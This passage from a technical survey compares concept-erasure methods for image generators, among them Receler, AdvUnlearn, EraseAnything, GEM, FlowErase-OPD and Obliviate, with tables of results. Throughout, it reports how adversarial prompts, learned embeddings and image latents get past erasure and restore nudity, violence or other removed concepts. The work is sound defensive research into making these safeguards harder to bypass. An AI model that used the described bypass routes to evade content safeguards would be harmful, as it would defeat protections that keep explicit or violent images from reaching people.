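| Concept Ablation | 89.1 | 91.0 |
| ESD-u | 4.1 | 39.1 |
| MACE | 4.3 | 84.6 |
| ESD-type loss at all timesteps | 1.9 | 77.9 |
| ESD-type loss after the switch only | 3.1 | 80.9 |
| Full ANT loss | 4.3 | 88.1 |

The full loss preserved other celebrities better than MACE alone while erasing the same share. Limiting the ESD-type loss to later timesteps accounts for three points of the improvement, and adding targets for the early steps and the empty prompt accounts for another seven. But ESD-u preserved only 39.1% of the other celebrities, while an ESD-type loss within the MACE setup preserved 77.9%, so most of ANT's advantage over ESD-u here comes from training the concepts separately and merging them.

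When used to erase 100 artistic styles, ANT removed them more thoroughly than MACE but preserved other artists' styles less well. The gap between its CLIP scores for kept and erased artists was 6.18, compared with 5.99 for MACE.

For nudity, ANT left 23 detected body parts on I2P, compared with 123 for ESD-u and 41 for SDD, with little change in FID. This result depends heavily on which weights ANT trains. Li and colleagues computed how much the loss would change each weight for many combinations of prompt and random seed, and trained only the weights whose change exceeded a threshold every time. Training the whole U-Net instead left 295 detections, more than ESD-u, and selecting weights from a single prompt and seed left 323. The nudity result is therefore much better evidence for ANT's weight selection than for its guidance timing.

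Li and colleagues tested ANT mainly on models with a U-Net. They left three things to future work: newer architectures, adversarial prompts, and methods that teach a model personalised concepts.

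## Receler and AdvUnlearn: training against adversarial prompts

ESD trains a model on the concept's name alone, so adversarial prompts can still produce the concept. Receler (2023) and AdvUnlearn (2024) keep the ESD loss but also search during training for inputs that bring the concept back, then train the model to suppress it for those inputs too. This makes the erasure harder to bypass with text prompts, but it can damage ordinary images, so each method also needs a way to limit the damage.

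### Why the ESD loss does not cover other inputs

The ESD loss can fall to zero while some other input still steers the image towards the concept as strongly as the name once did. The concept's name is just one point in the very large space of text vectors that the U-Net can take as input. The effect of training usually spreads to nearby points, but an algorithm searching for an adversarial prompt needs to find only one point that training has not affected. *AEGIS* (2026) attributes the weakness to the same cause, saying that most methods train on a single example of a concept, such as the word "nudity", which does not cover everything the concept includes.

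*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ESD model produced nudity for 14% of a set of I2P prompts as written, and for 80% after an algorithm had optimised them.

Receler and AdvUnlearn adapt adversarial training from image classification, where researchers train classifiers on inputs altered to fool them. To erase a concept, both methods alternate between searching for an input that restores the concept in the current model and updating the model to suppress the concept for that input.

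### Receler

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The eraser computes a correction, which the U-Net adds to the layer's output. Together, the erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. *Receler* trains them with the ESD loss.

A second loss confines the erasers to the parts of the image linked to the concept. The cross-attention maps show how strongly each location draws on the concept's name. Receler averages these maps over several layers and applies a threshold, which gives a mask M that is 1 where the concept appears to be and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

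L_reg = (1/L) Σ ‖o_l ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

Here o_l is the output of the eraser at layer l, L is the number of layers, and ⊙ means multiplication location by location. Because 1 − M is 0 inside the mask, only changes outside it add to the loss. When the concept is "car", the erasers can therefore change the car in a street scene freely, but the loss penalizes changes to the buildings.

The third component is adversarial training, which alternates between two steps. The first keeps the erasers fixed and searches for a prompt, made of vectors instead of words, that restores the concept. The second keeps that prompt fixed and trains the erasers to suppress the concept when the model is given the prompt.

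#### Results for Receler

Huang and colleagues erased each of ten everyday classes, such as "airplane" and "dog", from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested each model with plain prompts and with paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which might describe a stealth bomber without using the word "airplane". The table shows how often an object detector found the class.

| Method | Erased class, plain prompts (%) | Erased class, paraphrases (%) | Other classes (%) |
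|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| ESD | 17.1 | 39.9 | 75.9 |
| UCE | 17.1 | 42.4 | 81.6 |
| Receler | 14.9 | 17.6 | 82.1 |

ESD, UCE and Receler did about equally well with plain prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts more than doubled how often the ESD and UCE models still drew the erased concept, but hardly changed the rate for Receler. Receler's average includes one clear failure, since its model still drew cars for 62% of the paraphrases after training to erase "automobile".

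Adversarial training accounts for only part of this improvement, as a test of the separate components shows:

| Version | Erased class, paraphrases (%) | Other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD loss, whole model trained | 39.4 | 75.2 |
| ESD loss, erasers only | 34.9 | 77.4 |
| Erasers and mask | 26.3 | 79.8 |
| Erasers and adversarial training | 20.9 | 76.2 |
| Full method | 17.6 | 82.1 |

Adding adversarial training to the erasers lowered the rate for paraphrases by 14 percentage points but slightly worsened results for other classes. The mask alone lowered the rate by almost nine points, although its purpose was to protect the rest of the image. The model erased more and preserved more with both than with either one alone.

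Huang and colleagues also tested Receler and ESD with P4D and Ring-A-Bell, two published tools that search for adversarial prompts. For nudity, P4D's prompts succeeded in 31.2% of attempts against Receler and 54.3% against ESD, while Ring-A-Bell's succeeded in 1.1% against Receler and 55.8% against ESD. Violence was much harder to suppress, with Ring-A-Bell's prompts bringing it back in 59.2% of attempts against Receler and 86.0% against ESD.

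The gains were smaller on I2P's ordinary prompts, where NudeNet detected 115 exposed body parts in Receler's images and 139 in ESD's. Receler did little harm to everyday images. On COCO captions, its FID was 14.10, compared with 14.27 for the original model.

### AdvUnlearn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied what adversarial training costs and which part of the generator should receive it. They write erasure as a problem with two levels:

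minimise over θ: L_ESD(θ, c′)

where c′ is the input close to the concept's name c that best restores the concept in the model with weights θ.

The outer level applies the ESD loss to c′ instead of the plain name, and the inner level searches for c′. An input that restores the concept now may fail after the next weight update, so AdvUnlearn runs a new search before each of its 1,000 updates.

#### The cost in image quality

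Zhang and colleagues first applied this scheme to the U-Net without further changes. They measured attack success with UnlearnDiffAtk, a tool that optimises prompts by a different criterion from the one used in training. They took the test prompts from I2P and computed FID on images generated from 10,000 COCO captions.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100 | 16.70 |
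| ESD | U-Net | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Plain adversarial training cut attack success by 30 percentage points, but it raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48 and visibly damaged ordinary pictures. Each new adversarial input moves the weights further from their original values, and nothing in the training preserves the images generated from other prompts.

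AdvUnlearn adds a term that protects them:

L = L_ESD(θ, c′) + γ E ‖ε_θ(x_t, r, t) − ε*(x_t, r, t)‖²

Here r is an ordinary prompt from a list of 243, such as "a photo of" followed by an object's name, and γ is the term's weight. This term penalises the edited model when its prediction for r differs from the original model's. A language model first removes prompts related to the erased concept, so that the two parts of the loss do not conflict.

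In the U-Net, this term restored most of the image quality but removed most of the robustness. Attack success rose again to 64.79%, close to ESD's 73.24%.

#### Training the text encoder

Moving the training to the text encoder gave a much better balance between robustness and image quality, with attack success of 21.13% and almost the same FID as the U-Net version. The encoder also has fewer parameters, so training can converge faster. Its position may also help, because every prompt passes through the encoder before the U-Net uses it. The U-Net is unchanged and can still generate the concept, so the protection lasts only as long as the edited encoder stays in place.

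Applying the ESD loss to the text encoder without the other components gave the lowest attack success in the table, 3.52%, but the model had largely lost the ability to draw ordinary scenes (FID 59.10), so it had trouble drawing nudity as well. Yin and colleagues' own method showed a more extreme version of this problem when they removed the term that preserves ordinary prompts. Attack success fell to zero and FID rose to 87.27.

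The published tests do not include a text encoder trained with the preservation term but without the adversarial search, so they do not show how much of AdvUnlearn's success comes from the search and how much from the choice of encoder. The search does seem to matter, because cutting it from 30 steps to one raised attack success from 21.13% to 28.87%. The cut also reduced the time per update from 79 to 12 seconds, and the full run on one graphics card from about 22 hours to a little over three.

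Even the full method lowered the CLIP score to 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD and 0.311 for the original model. This is a large drop for a measure that usually changes little after erasure.

#### What the result depends on

The choice of ordinary prompts had a large effect on attack success. It was 45.07% with object names from ImageNet and 21.13% with names from COCO, although FID was nearly the same. Skipping the language model's check raised the COCO figure to 38.03%. A prompt that seems harmless can still lead the model to draw exposed skin, and the preservation term then retains some of what the ESD loss is meant to remove.

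Raising the weight γ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but increased the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for erasing nudity.

For nudity, attack success kept falling as more layers of the encoder were trained. For styles and objects, training the first layer was enough. These narrower concepts were also easier to keep erased under attack. Attack success against AdvUnlearn was 2% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD. AdvUnlearn also had the better FID in both cases.

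#### Transfer to other models

A text encoder is a separate component, so a developer can move an edited one into another generator that uses the same kind of encoder. Zhang and colleagues put the encoder they had trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 into version 1.5 and two customised models, DreamShaper and Protogen, without further training.

| Model | Attack success with its own encoder (%) | With the AdvUnlearn encoder (%) | FID before | FID after |
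|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74 | 16.20 | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10 | 42.96 | 20.63 | 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14 | 61.27 | 23.01 | 27.40 |

The transfer worked very well for version 1.5, which is closely related to 1.4. It was much weaker for the customised models, and in DreamShaper most attempts still succeeded. The paper calls the encoder effective in all three, which overstates the result for DreamShaper.

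### Later comparisons

Yin and colleagues compared both methods with ESD and their own method, S-GRACE, which also trains the text encoder against adversarial inputs. The table gives the average success rate over ordinary prompts and three kinds of adversarial prompt.

| Erased concept | ESD (%) | Receler (%) | AdvUnlearn (%) | S-GRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 48.77 | 25.33 | 16.38 | 8.80 |
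| Violence | 69.53 | 66.29 | – | 22.52 |
| Van Gogh's style | 19.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Church | 43.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Parachute | 30.50 | 18.00 | 12.50 | 1.00 |
| Garbage truck | 13.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Tench | 18.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

Both older methods clearly beat ESD on styles, objects and nudity, but S-GRACE matched or beat them on every concept with only four minutes of training. Small differences in this table mean little, because Yin and colleagues ran some of the tests and copied other figures from earlier papers.

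Receler's result for violence is only slightly better than ESD's. Yin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the more complex meaning of concepts like violence. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that violence covers several different kinds of scene. A search that starts from a single word may not reach them.

They also offer a reason why adversarial training takes so much compute. The search for adversarial inputs should compare noise predictions over many random samples to judge whether an input restores the concept, but AdvUnlearn saves time by using one new sample at each step. In their tests on nudity, inputs found this way produced images with a CLIP similarity to the concept of 23.35, compared with 26.16 for a search with ten times as many samples. Using fewer samples therefore trains the model against weaker adversarial inputs.

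#### Erasing many concepts

Both methods had trouble erasing many concepts at once. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, used them to erase 50 celebrities. A face classifier recognised none of the 50 afterwards, but with AdvUnlearn it also recognised only 2.84% of the celebrities the model was supposed to keep, compared with 89.12% for the original model. AdvUnlearn also damaged pictures of everyday scenes, raising FID on COCO captions from about 14.7 to 47.38. Receler's FID was only 15.85, but its pictures of the celebrities it was supposed to keep no longer matched their prompts, and their CLIP score fell from 34.87 to 13.37.

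Erasing 100 artistic styles raised AdvUnlearn's FID to 43.24. Receler failed to remove the styles. Tian and colleagues suggest this may be because its mask selects a region to edit, while a style covers the whole picture. But Yin and colleagues found that Receler removed Van Gogh's style completely, so the mask cannot be the whole explanation, and the number of styles probably mattered too.

AdvUnlearn performed better in their test of nudity alone. NudeNet detected fewer than 30 exposed body parts in the images it generated from I2P prompts, compared with 160 for Receler and 315 for ESD-x. This again came with worse image quality, with an FID of 17.18 compared with 15.32 for Receler.

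### Robustness to other kinds of input

Models that resist one kind of adversarial prompt often resist similar kinds. AdvUnlearn did about as well against UnlearnDiffAtk as against P4D, whose search for prompts resembles the one used in AdvUnlearn's training. Two other attacks, which produce readable text, succeeded in less than 6% of attempts to generate nudity.

Protection from adversarial training carries over less well to learned embeddings, the text vectors that textual inversion finds from pictures of a concept. These vectors need not correspond to any word, so there are many more possibilities to search. Zhang and colleagues found that learned embeddings restored nudity in 39.44% of attempts against AdvUnlearn, and objects in 24% to 48%.

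Later tests found an even wider gap. *BARRIER* (2026) compared AdvUnlearn with STEREO and with a method also called BARRIER, which uses no adversarial training. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) designed STEREO to resist learned embeddings. The table shows attack success for nudity.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Ring-A-Bell (%) | Learned embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 |
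| AdvUnlearn | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 |
| STEREO | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 |
| BARRIER | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 |

AdvUnlearn stopped nearly all the adversarial prompts but only about a third of the learned embeddings. BARRIER stopped far fewer of the prompts but far more of the embeddings, so the ranking of two methods can reverse when the kind of input changes. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn 3.40% of the time in this test, far below the 21.13% that Zhang and colleagues had measured, which suggests that results from different groups are not interchangeable.

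Srivatsan and colleagues argue that alternating training misses "blind spots" among the possible text vectors, and that the model loses quality as it is trained against more inputs. STEREO has two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept and searching for inputs that restore it, and keeps only those inputs. The second erases the concept once from the original model, steering it away from all the collected inputs and towards an anchor concept.

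*SuMa* (2025) also finds that STEREO resists learned embeddings where AdvUnlearn does not, but reports that STEREO reduces image quality. This reduction seems to depend on the concept. STEREO and AdvUnlearn had almost the same FID after erasing nudity in the BARRIER tests, but for Van Gogh's style, Yin and colleagues report 16.19 for STEREO and 14.06 for AdvUnlearn.

Ordinary language can also get past adversarial training. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025) used a language model to write prompts, and found both ESD and Receler vulnerable to them. After Mickey Mouse was erased, CLIP identified him more often in images from each of these prompts than in images from a prompt with his name. CLIP had to choose between Mickey Mouse and ten similar concepts, so some of those images may only have looked more like him than like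 the alternatives.

Inputs other than text are even harder to defend against. In *M-ErasureBench*, Receler's models reproduced the erased object in 14.8% of images under adversarial prompts, 56.0% with learned embeddings and 94.4% when generation began from a latent computed from a picture of the object. *VisualErase* argues that any defence that only suppresses text has this limit, because the model can still generate the concept from other inputs.

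## Erasure in FLUX and in autoregressive image generators

The methods described so far mostly edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, which predicts noise with a U-Net. FLUX, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, and the later versions of Stable Diffusion use a transformer and predict a velocity. Autoregressive generators such as Janus-Pro and Liquid generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text. ESD's target has a counterpart in both kinds of model, but it often removes less of the concept than it did in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In autoregressive models, a direct translation of the target can ruin the images before it removes the concept.

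### From noise to velocity

Flow matching, the training method behind FLUX, connects each image to random noise by a straight line. For a clean latent x_0, noise ε and a noise level σ between 0 and 1, the noisy latent is

z = (1 − σ)x_0 + σε

The network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x_0, which points from the image to the noise. The sampler starts at σ = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity until σ reaches 0. For example, if one number in the clean latent is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0, the velocity is 0.8. At σ = 0.5 the latent is 0.6, and subtracting 0.5 × 0.8 recovers 0.2.

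*Haste Makes Waste?* gives the ESD loss for these models, with v* for the frozen teacher's prediction:

L = ‖v_θ(z, c, t) − (v*(z, t) − η[v*(z, c, t) − v*(z, t)])‖²

The target has the same form as before because a velocity prediction v implies a noise prediction, z + (1 − σ)v. For the same latent z, two noise predictions therefore differ by 1 − σ times the difference between the velocities. But the velocity loss puts more weight on very noisy latents, because an error in the implied noise adds 1/(1 − σ)² times as much to it as to the noise loss, or 100 times as much at σ = 0.9.

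### One sequence for text and image

FLUX.1-dev, an open model with 12 billion parameters, joins text and image tokens into one sequence, and its attention layers let every token attend to every other. It has no separate cross-attention layers, so the choice between ESD-x and ESD-u has no exact equivalent. Researchers usually train low-rank adapters (LoRAs) instead. A LoRA is a pair of small matrices whose product the model adds to a frozen weight matrix.

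FLUX has a second text encoder, T5, which works on whole sentences. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude" and found "lean", "deer" and "girl". Such a list would be of little use to methods like AGE, which look for related concepts among neighbouring text embeddings. T5's embeddings are also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, so searching for adversarial prompts during training takes more computation.

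Guidance also works differently in FLUX.1-dev, which takes the guidance strength as an input and returns an already guided prediction in one pass. The difference that ESD subtracts therefore depends on this setting. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, raising the strength from 1.0 to 3.5 made the difference about 3.6 times as large, so the same η can push the model away from the concept much more strongly.

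### EraseAnything and EraseAnything++

EraseAnything, an earlier method from the same group as EraseAnything++, trains a LoRA on FLUX with the velocity form of the ESD loss and a penalty on the attention from other tokens to the concept's name. Setting this attention to zero without training also removed the concept, but misspelling the name brought it back. The training therefore also shuffles the words of each prompt so that the model cannot learn to ignore a fixed position.

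Two further terms protect other content. One keeps the velocity predictions for unrelated concepts close to the original model's. The other is meant to make the attention features of the concept's name resemble those of three unrelated concepts rather than those of a synonym. A language model chooses the unrelated concepts because T5's embeddings reflect meaning poorly.

EraseAnything++ changes how training balances erasure against preservation. Let g_e and g_p be the gradients of the two losses. The method follows g_e unless this would raise the preservation loss faster than a tolerance s allows. In that case it uses

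d = g_e + λg_p, with λ = (−g_p · g_e − s)/‖g_p‖²

Suppose g_e = (2, −1), g_p = (0, 1) and s = 0.2. The second component of g_e would undo preservation, so λ = 0.8 and the update becomes (2, −0.2). The first component, which does not affect preservation, stays the same. Computing both gradients separately would double the computation, so in practice the method adjusts λ according to how much the preservation loss changed after the previous step.

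Fan, Jiang and colleagues counted exposed body parts in FLUX.1-dev's images for all the I2P prompts, and measured image quality on 10,000 COCO captions.

| Method | Exposed body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 28.07 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 |

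ESD-u removed 48% of the detections, compared with 83% in the original experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE removed the most but did obvious damage to ordinary images. EraseAnything++ removed almost as many without that damage, although it improved only slightly on its predecessor. The paper describes EraseAnything++'s attack success rates as the lowest in every test, but its results show a lower rate for ESD-x against Ring-A-Bell (11.01% compared with 22.93%).

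ESD's poor result on FLUX depends partly on its settings. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif tuned η and the learning rate for each method, then tested the models on 1,000 explicit prompts. NudeNet flagged 25.6% of images from the original FLUX.1-dev, 8.2% after EraseAnything and 5.7% after ESD, with no loss in an image-quality score. A second detector flagged more images (61.1%, 45.5% and 32.5%, respectively) but ranked the two methods in the same order. Well-tuned ESD can therefore work on a flow-matching transformer, and comparisons that use its default settings may understate how well it works.

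EraseAnything++ also works on video generators, where attention links the frames and a concept missing from the first frames can return later. It applies the image losses to the first frame and then trains on the whole clip. With the video generator Open-Sora, the share of frames showing nudity fell from 58.56% to 17.29% on detailed prompts. Nudity appeared later in 7.18% of videos that started without it, compared with 23.57% without the whole-clip training.

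### Training over whole denoising paths

ESD trains on only one latent from each denoising path. Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, train on many steps of the same path. Their method first generates an image from a safe anchor prompt, such as "fully dressed". It then gives the model the latents from that path together with the unwanted prompt, and trains it to make the same path likely. The loss is

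(log Z + Σ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) − log β − Σ log q(x_t | x_{t−1}))²

Here p_θ is the probability of each denoising step under the unwanted prompt c, q is the probability of the corresponding step in the noise-adding direction, and Z is a number learned during training. The constant β is the reward for following the anchor's path. The formula comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce outcomes with probability proportional to a reward. Because every anchor path has the same reward, EraseFlow doesn't need a detector to score the images.

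On Stable Diffusion 1.4, adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk restored nudity in 33.89% of attempts against EraseFlow and 78.81% against ESD. EraseFlow trained in under three minutes, compared with 45 for ESD, but needed 42 GB of memory instead of 12. AdvUnlearn was more robust than either, with nudity restored in 16.94% of attempts, but took a day to train.

*GEM* shows that on FLUX this objective is close to something simpler. FLUX's sampler is deterministic, so the q terms drop out. In practice log β is also set far above log Z, which means that training only ever pushes the probability of the anchor's path upwards. If each denoising step follows a normal distribution around the predicted next latent, raising its probability amounts to reducing a squared error:

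Σ w_t ‖v_θ(x_t, c, t) − v*(x_t, a, t)‖²

This is essentially Concept Ablation's loss for an anchor a, written with velocities and summed along one path. The two versions gave similar results on FLUX.1-dev. With the original EraseFlow loss, nudity appeared in 9.77% of images for I2P prompts and 42.46% for Ring-A-Bell prompts. With the simpler loss, the rates were 8.49% and 44.91%.

GEM, the method in the same paper, generates its latents from the unwanted prompt, as ESD does, but uses several consecutive steps from each path. Its loss is

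max(0, ‖v_θ(c) − v*(a)‖ − η‖v_θ(c) − v*(c)‖)

The first distance pulls the student towards the teacher's prediction for the anchor, and the second pushes it away from the teacher's prediction for the concept. At η = 1, the loss reaches zero once the student's prediction is at least as close to the anchor's as to the concept's. ESD instead keeps training towards a fixed point on the opposite side of the unconditional prediction from the concept's. GEM trains only the early steps, which ANT tries to leave unchanged.

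The table gives results for FLUX.1-dev with nudity erased. The direct prompts are explicit requests for nudity. FID measures the distance between the edited model's images and the original model's.

| Method | I2P images flagged (%) | Direct prompts flagged (%) | FID | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.20 | 77 | 0 | – |
| ESD | 17.62 | 56 | 4.12 | 32 |
| EraseFlow | 9.77 | 42 | 8.32 | 16 |
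| GEM | 6.77 | 10 | 8.20 | 3 |

GEM removed the most nudity, but it moved ordinary images about twice as far from the originals as ESD did. ESD was much better at erasing a named person than nudity, which agrees with the earlier finding that it removes specific people and characters better than broad kinds of content. After erasure with either method, Albert Einstein appeared in one image out of 100. However, the models drew three other public figures recognisably in only 55% of attempts after ESD, compared with 83% after GEM.

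GEM differs from ESD in its anchor, its loss and its use of several steps per path. The paper does not separate the effects of the pull, the push and the choice of path, and leaves that to later work.

### Models that need only a few steps

FLUX.1 Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo generate an image in one to four steps. Their developers distilled them from slower models, training each to reproduce in a few large steps what its teacher does in many small ones. *Haste Makes Waste?* found that generating images in so few steps makes nudity more common and harder to erase. NudeNet flagged nudity in 24.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Turbo's teacher, and 32.3% of images from Turbo. ESD lowered these rates to 8.2% and 15.0%. On Schnell, whose teacher is not public, even tuned ESD lowered the rate only from 23.5% to 17.9%.

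Fast generation and erasure do not seem to conflict directly. Ziv and Sharif found that the gradients of the two training objectives were almost perpendicular, so a step towards one had little effect on the other. Distillation more likely hinders erasure by changing the predictions that ESD compares. It builds guidance into the conditional prediction and does not train the unconditional one, so the difference between them no longer isolates the concept well. In Schnell, that difference is also two to five times as large as in FLUX.1-dev, and small changes to the weights or latents alter the predictions over four times as much. Both problems are worst at high noise levels, where few-step sampling places most of ESD's training latents. Ziv and Sharif present these as likely contributors, since they did not establish the full cause.

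The DICE method keeps the ESD loss and EraseAnything's attention penalty but changes how the latents are made. It generates a finished image of the concept, then adds noise at a level drawn uniformly from the full range. Another loss term keeps the model's velocity predictions close to those of the original few-step model. After DICE, NudeNet flagged 4.6% of images from Schnell and 3.2% from Turbo. The second detector still flagged 43.1% of Turbo's images, down from 66.5%.

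The number of sampling steps also affects how well erasure works. On FLUX.1-dev edited with EraseAnything, NudeNet flagged 8.2% of images made in 50 steps and 10.0% of those made in 16. Lowering the step count to save time can therefore weaken the edit slightly.

### FlowErase-OPD: many teachers, one student

*FlowErase-RL* replaces the ESD target with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. For nudity, the score combines a detector's output with the image's CLIP similarity to a version of the prompt without nudity. Other training batches use unrelated prompts and reward images that match the prompts and stay close to reference images. When erasure is going well, more of the training uses these unrelated prompts.

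FlowErase-RL worked well for one concept but poorly for twelve at once. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a separate FlowErase-RL model for each concept and uses all twelve as teachers for one student. The original model is a thirteenth teacher and supplies targets for ordinary COCO captions, because learning only from the erasure teachers would gradually degrade the student's images of everything else.

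"OPD" stands for on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the states that its own actions lead to. Each training pass works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a teacher and a matching prompt, such as one that mentions nudity.
2. The student denoises random noise in 12 steps, producing its own path of latents.
3. At every latent on this path, the chosen teacher predicts where the next step should lead.
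4. Training reduces the squared distance between the student's next latent and the teacher's, summed over the path.

The student and teacher start each step from the same latent, so this again amounts to matching velocities. Unlike in ESD, the target is the prediction of a model that has already learned to avoid the concept, so it doesn't include the unreliable difference between conditional and unconditional predictions. This may explain why training on the student's own path works here, although it caused problems for the ESD loss on few-step models.

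Some concepts are harder to erase than others, and nudity overlaps with the many pictures of people in COCO. The method tracks the student's average error for each concept, then samples and weights the harder ones more heavily. It increases the share of ordinary captions only when the error for the hardest concept is low enough.

Sun and colleagues tested everything on FLUX.1 Schnell with the I2P prompts, and ran the competing methods themselves.

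| Method | Concepts erased together | Exposed body parts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 602 | 21.98 |
| ESD | 1 | 419 | 21.60 |
| ESD | 12 | 482 | 13.65 |
| EraseAnything | 1 | 360 | 23.23 |
| FlowErase-RL | 1 | 53 | 21.27 |
| FlowErase-RL | 12 | 168 | 64.74 |
| FlowErase-OPD | 12 | 66 | 21.11 |

FlowErase-OPD removed 89% of the detections and ESD 30%. Poor settings probably don't fully explain ESD's low figure, because the tuned version in *Haste Makes Waste?* removed only 24% of flagged images on the same model. Sun and colleagues' earlier method left even fewer detected body parts, 53, when it erased nudity alone. FlowErase-OPD nearly matches this while also erasing eleven other concepts, but it requires training twelve teachers first.

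Detections of female breasts fell from 188 to 21, but detections of genitalia rose from 5 to 11. The latter may be false positives, which NudeNet often produces in this category. Across I2P and six sets of adversarial prompts, an average of 6.1% of the original detections remained after FlowErase-OPD, compared with 8.7% after single-concept FlowErase-RL and 50.8% after ESD.

### Drawing an image token by token

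An autoregressive generator represents an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, with each token standing for a small patch. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it predicts a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. A decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. These generators don't predict noise, which is the output that ESD modifies.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAR*, made the first attempt to adapt ESD to an autoregressive model, Janus-Pro. Applying ESD to randomly chosen patches damaged the images, and the erasure generalised badly. For example, erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts containing "naked". They suggest this happened because most patches have little to do with the concept, and because the language model inside Janus-Pro separates related words more sharply than CLIP does.

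EAR therefore trains on pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one with a substitute. It adds up the error over a window of neighbouring tokens before each update and skips windows where the error is small, since these probably do not show the concept. The paper presents the target with negative guidance, but the loss for each window uses only the substitute's output as the target, which corresponds to η = 0. EAR removed an average of 79% of the target concepts in its own benchmark. Each new concept needs its own set of prompt pairs.

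#### Obliviate's target

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, return to negative guidance. They apply it to logits, the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities. With ℓ* for the teacher's logits and x_<k for the tokens before position k, the target is

ℓ*(x_<k) − η[ℓ*(x_<k, c) − ℓ*(x_<k)]

After the softmax, the target probability of a token is proportional to

p*(token) × (p*(token)/p*(token | c))^η

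where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens. By Bayes' rule, this is ESD's original formula, P*(x)/P*(c|x)^η, applied to the next token. The formula is safer here than in a diffusion model. The vocabulary is finite, so the probabilities can always sum to one. There is still an approximation, because applying the formula token by token does not generally give the same distribution as applying it to whole images.

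Suppose the next patch can be red, grey or blue. With the prompt "Coca-Cola", the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and with an empty prompt they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. At η = 1, the values before rescaling are 0.2²/0.6 ≈ 0.07 for red and 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8 each for grey and blue. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.04 for red and 0.48 each for grey and blue.

#### Three changes that make it work

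In a direct translation of ESD to autoregressive generators, the teacher generates one image from the concept's name and another from an empty prompt, and training compares the teacher's predictions at the same position in each. But the two images soon diverge. By the middle of the sequence, one may show a can on a table and the other a mountain, so the difference between the predictions reflects the whole scene rather than just the concept. On Liquid, training with this target degraded the images before the Coca-Cola branding disappeared.

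Obliviate instead generates a single image from the concept's name and gives the teacher the same earlier tokens for both predictions. Only the prompt differs, so comparing the predictions shows where the prompt still moves the image towards the concept. With a diffusion teacher, ESD needs no such step because it makes both predictions from the same noisy latent.

The method also trains on every token of the image at once. A transformer can compute the predictions for all tokens in one pass when it already has the full sequence. Training on isolated tokens had erased nothing after 40 updates, whereas training on whole sequences showed results within 20.

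Obliviate's last change is to the loss, which uses the KL divergence to train the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. Training the student to choose one particular token would be needlessly strict, because many different tokens can produce almost the same image patch. When Shakibania and colleagues trained on single target tokens instead, nudity rates were similar but FID rose from 15.41 to 23.24, so the KL loss mainly protects image quality.

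#### Results for Obliviate

On Liquid, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 91.58% to 3.15% for Ring-A-Bell's difficult prompts and from 17.83% to 5.26% for the more ordinary prompts of I2P. However, Ring-A-Bell's designers optimised their prompts against Stable Diffusion, and Shakibania and colleagues did not test attacks tailored to the edited models.

Janus-Pro allows a comparison with EAR. The first four rows show the percentage of images in which a detector found the concept.

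| Test on Janus-Pro | Original | EAR | Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell prompts | 55.79 | 11.58 | 1.05 |
| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 62.08 | 28.33 | 18.11 |
| Gore | 94.74 | 88.06 | 77.83 |
| Coca-Cola branding | 87.77 | 85.61 | 0.18 |
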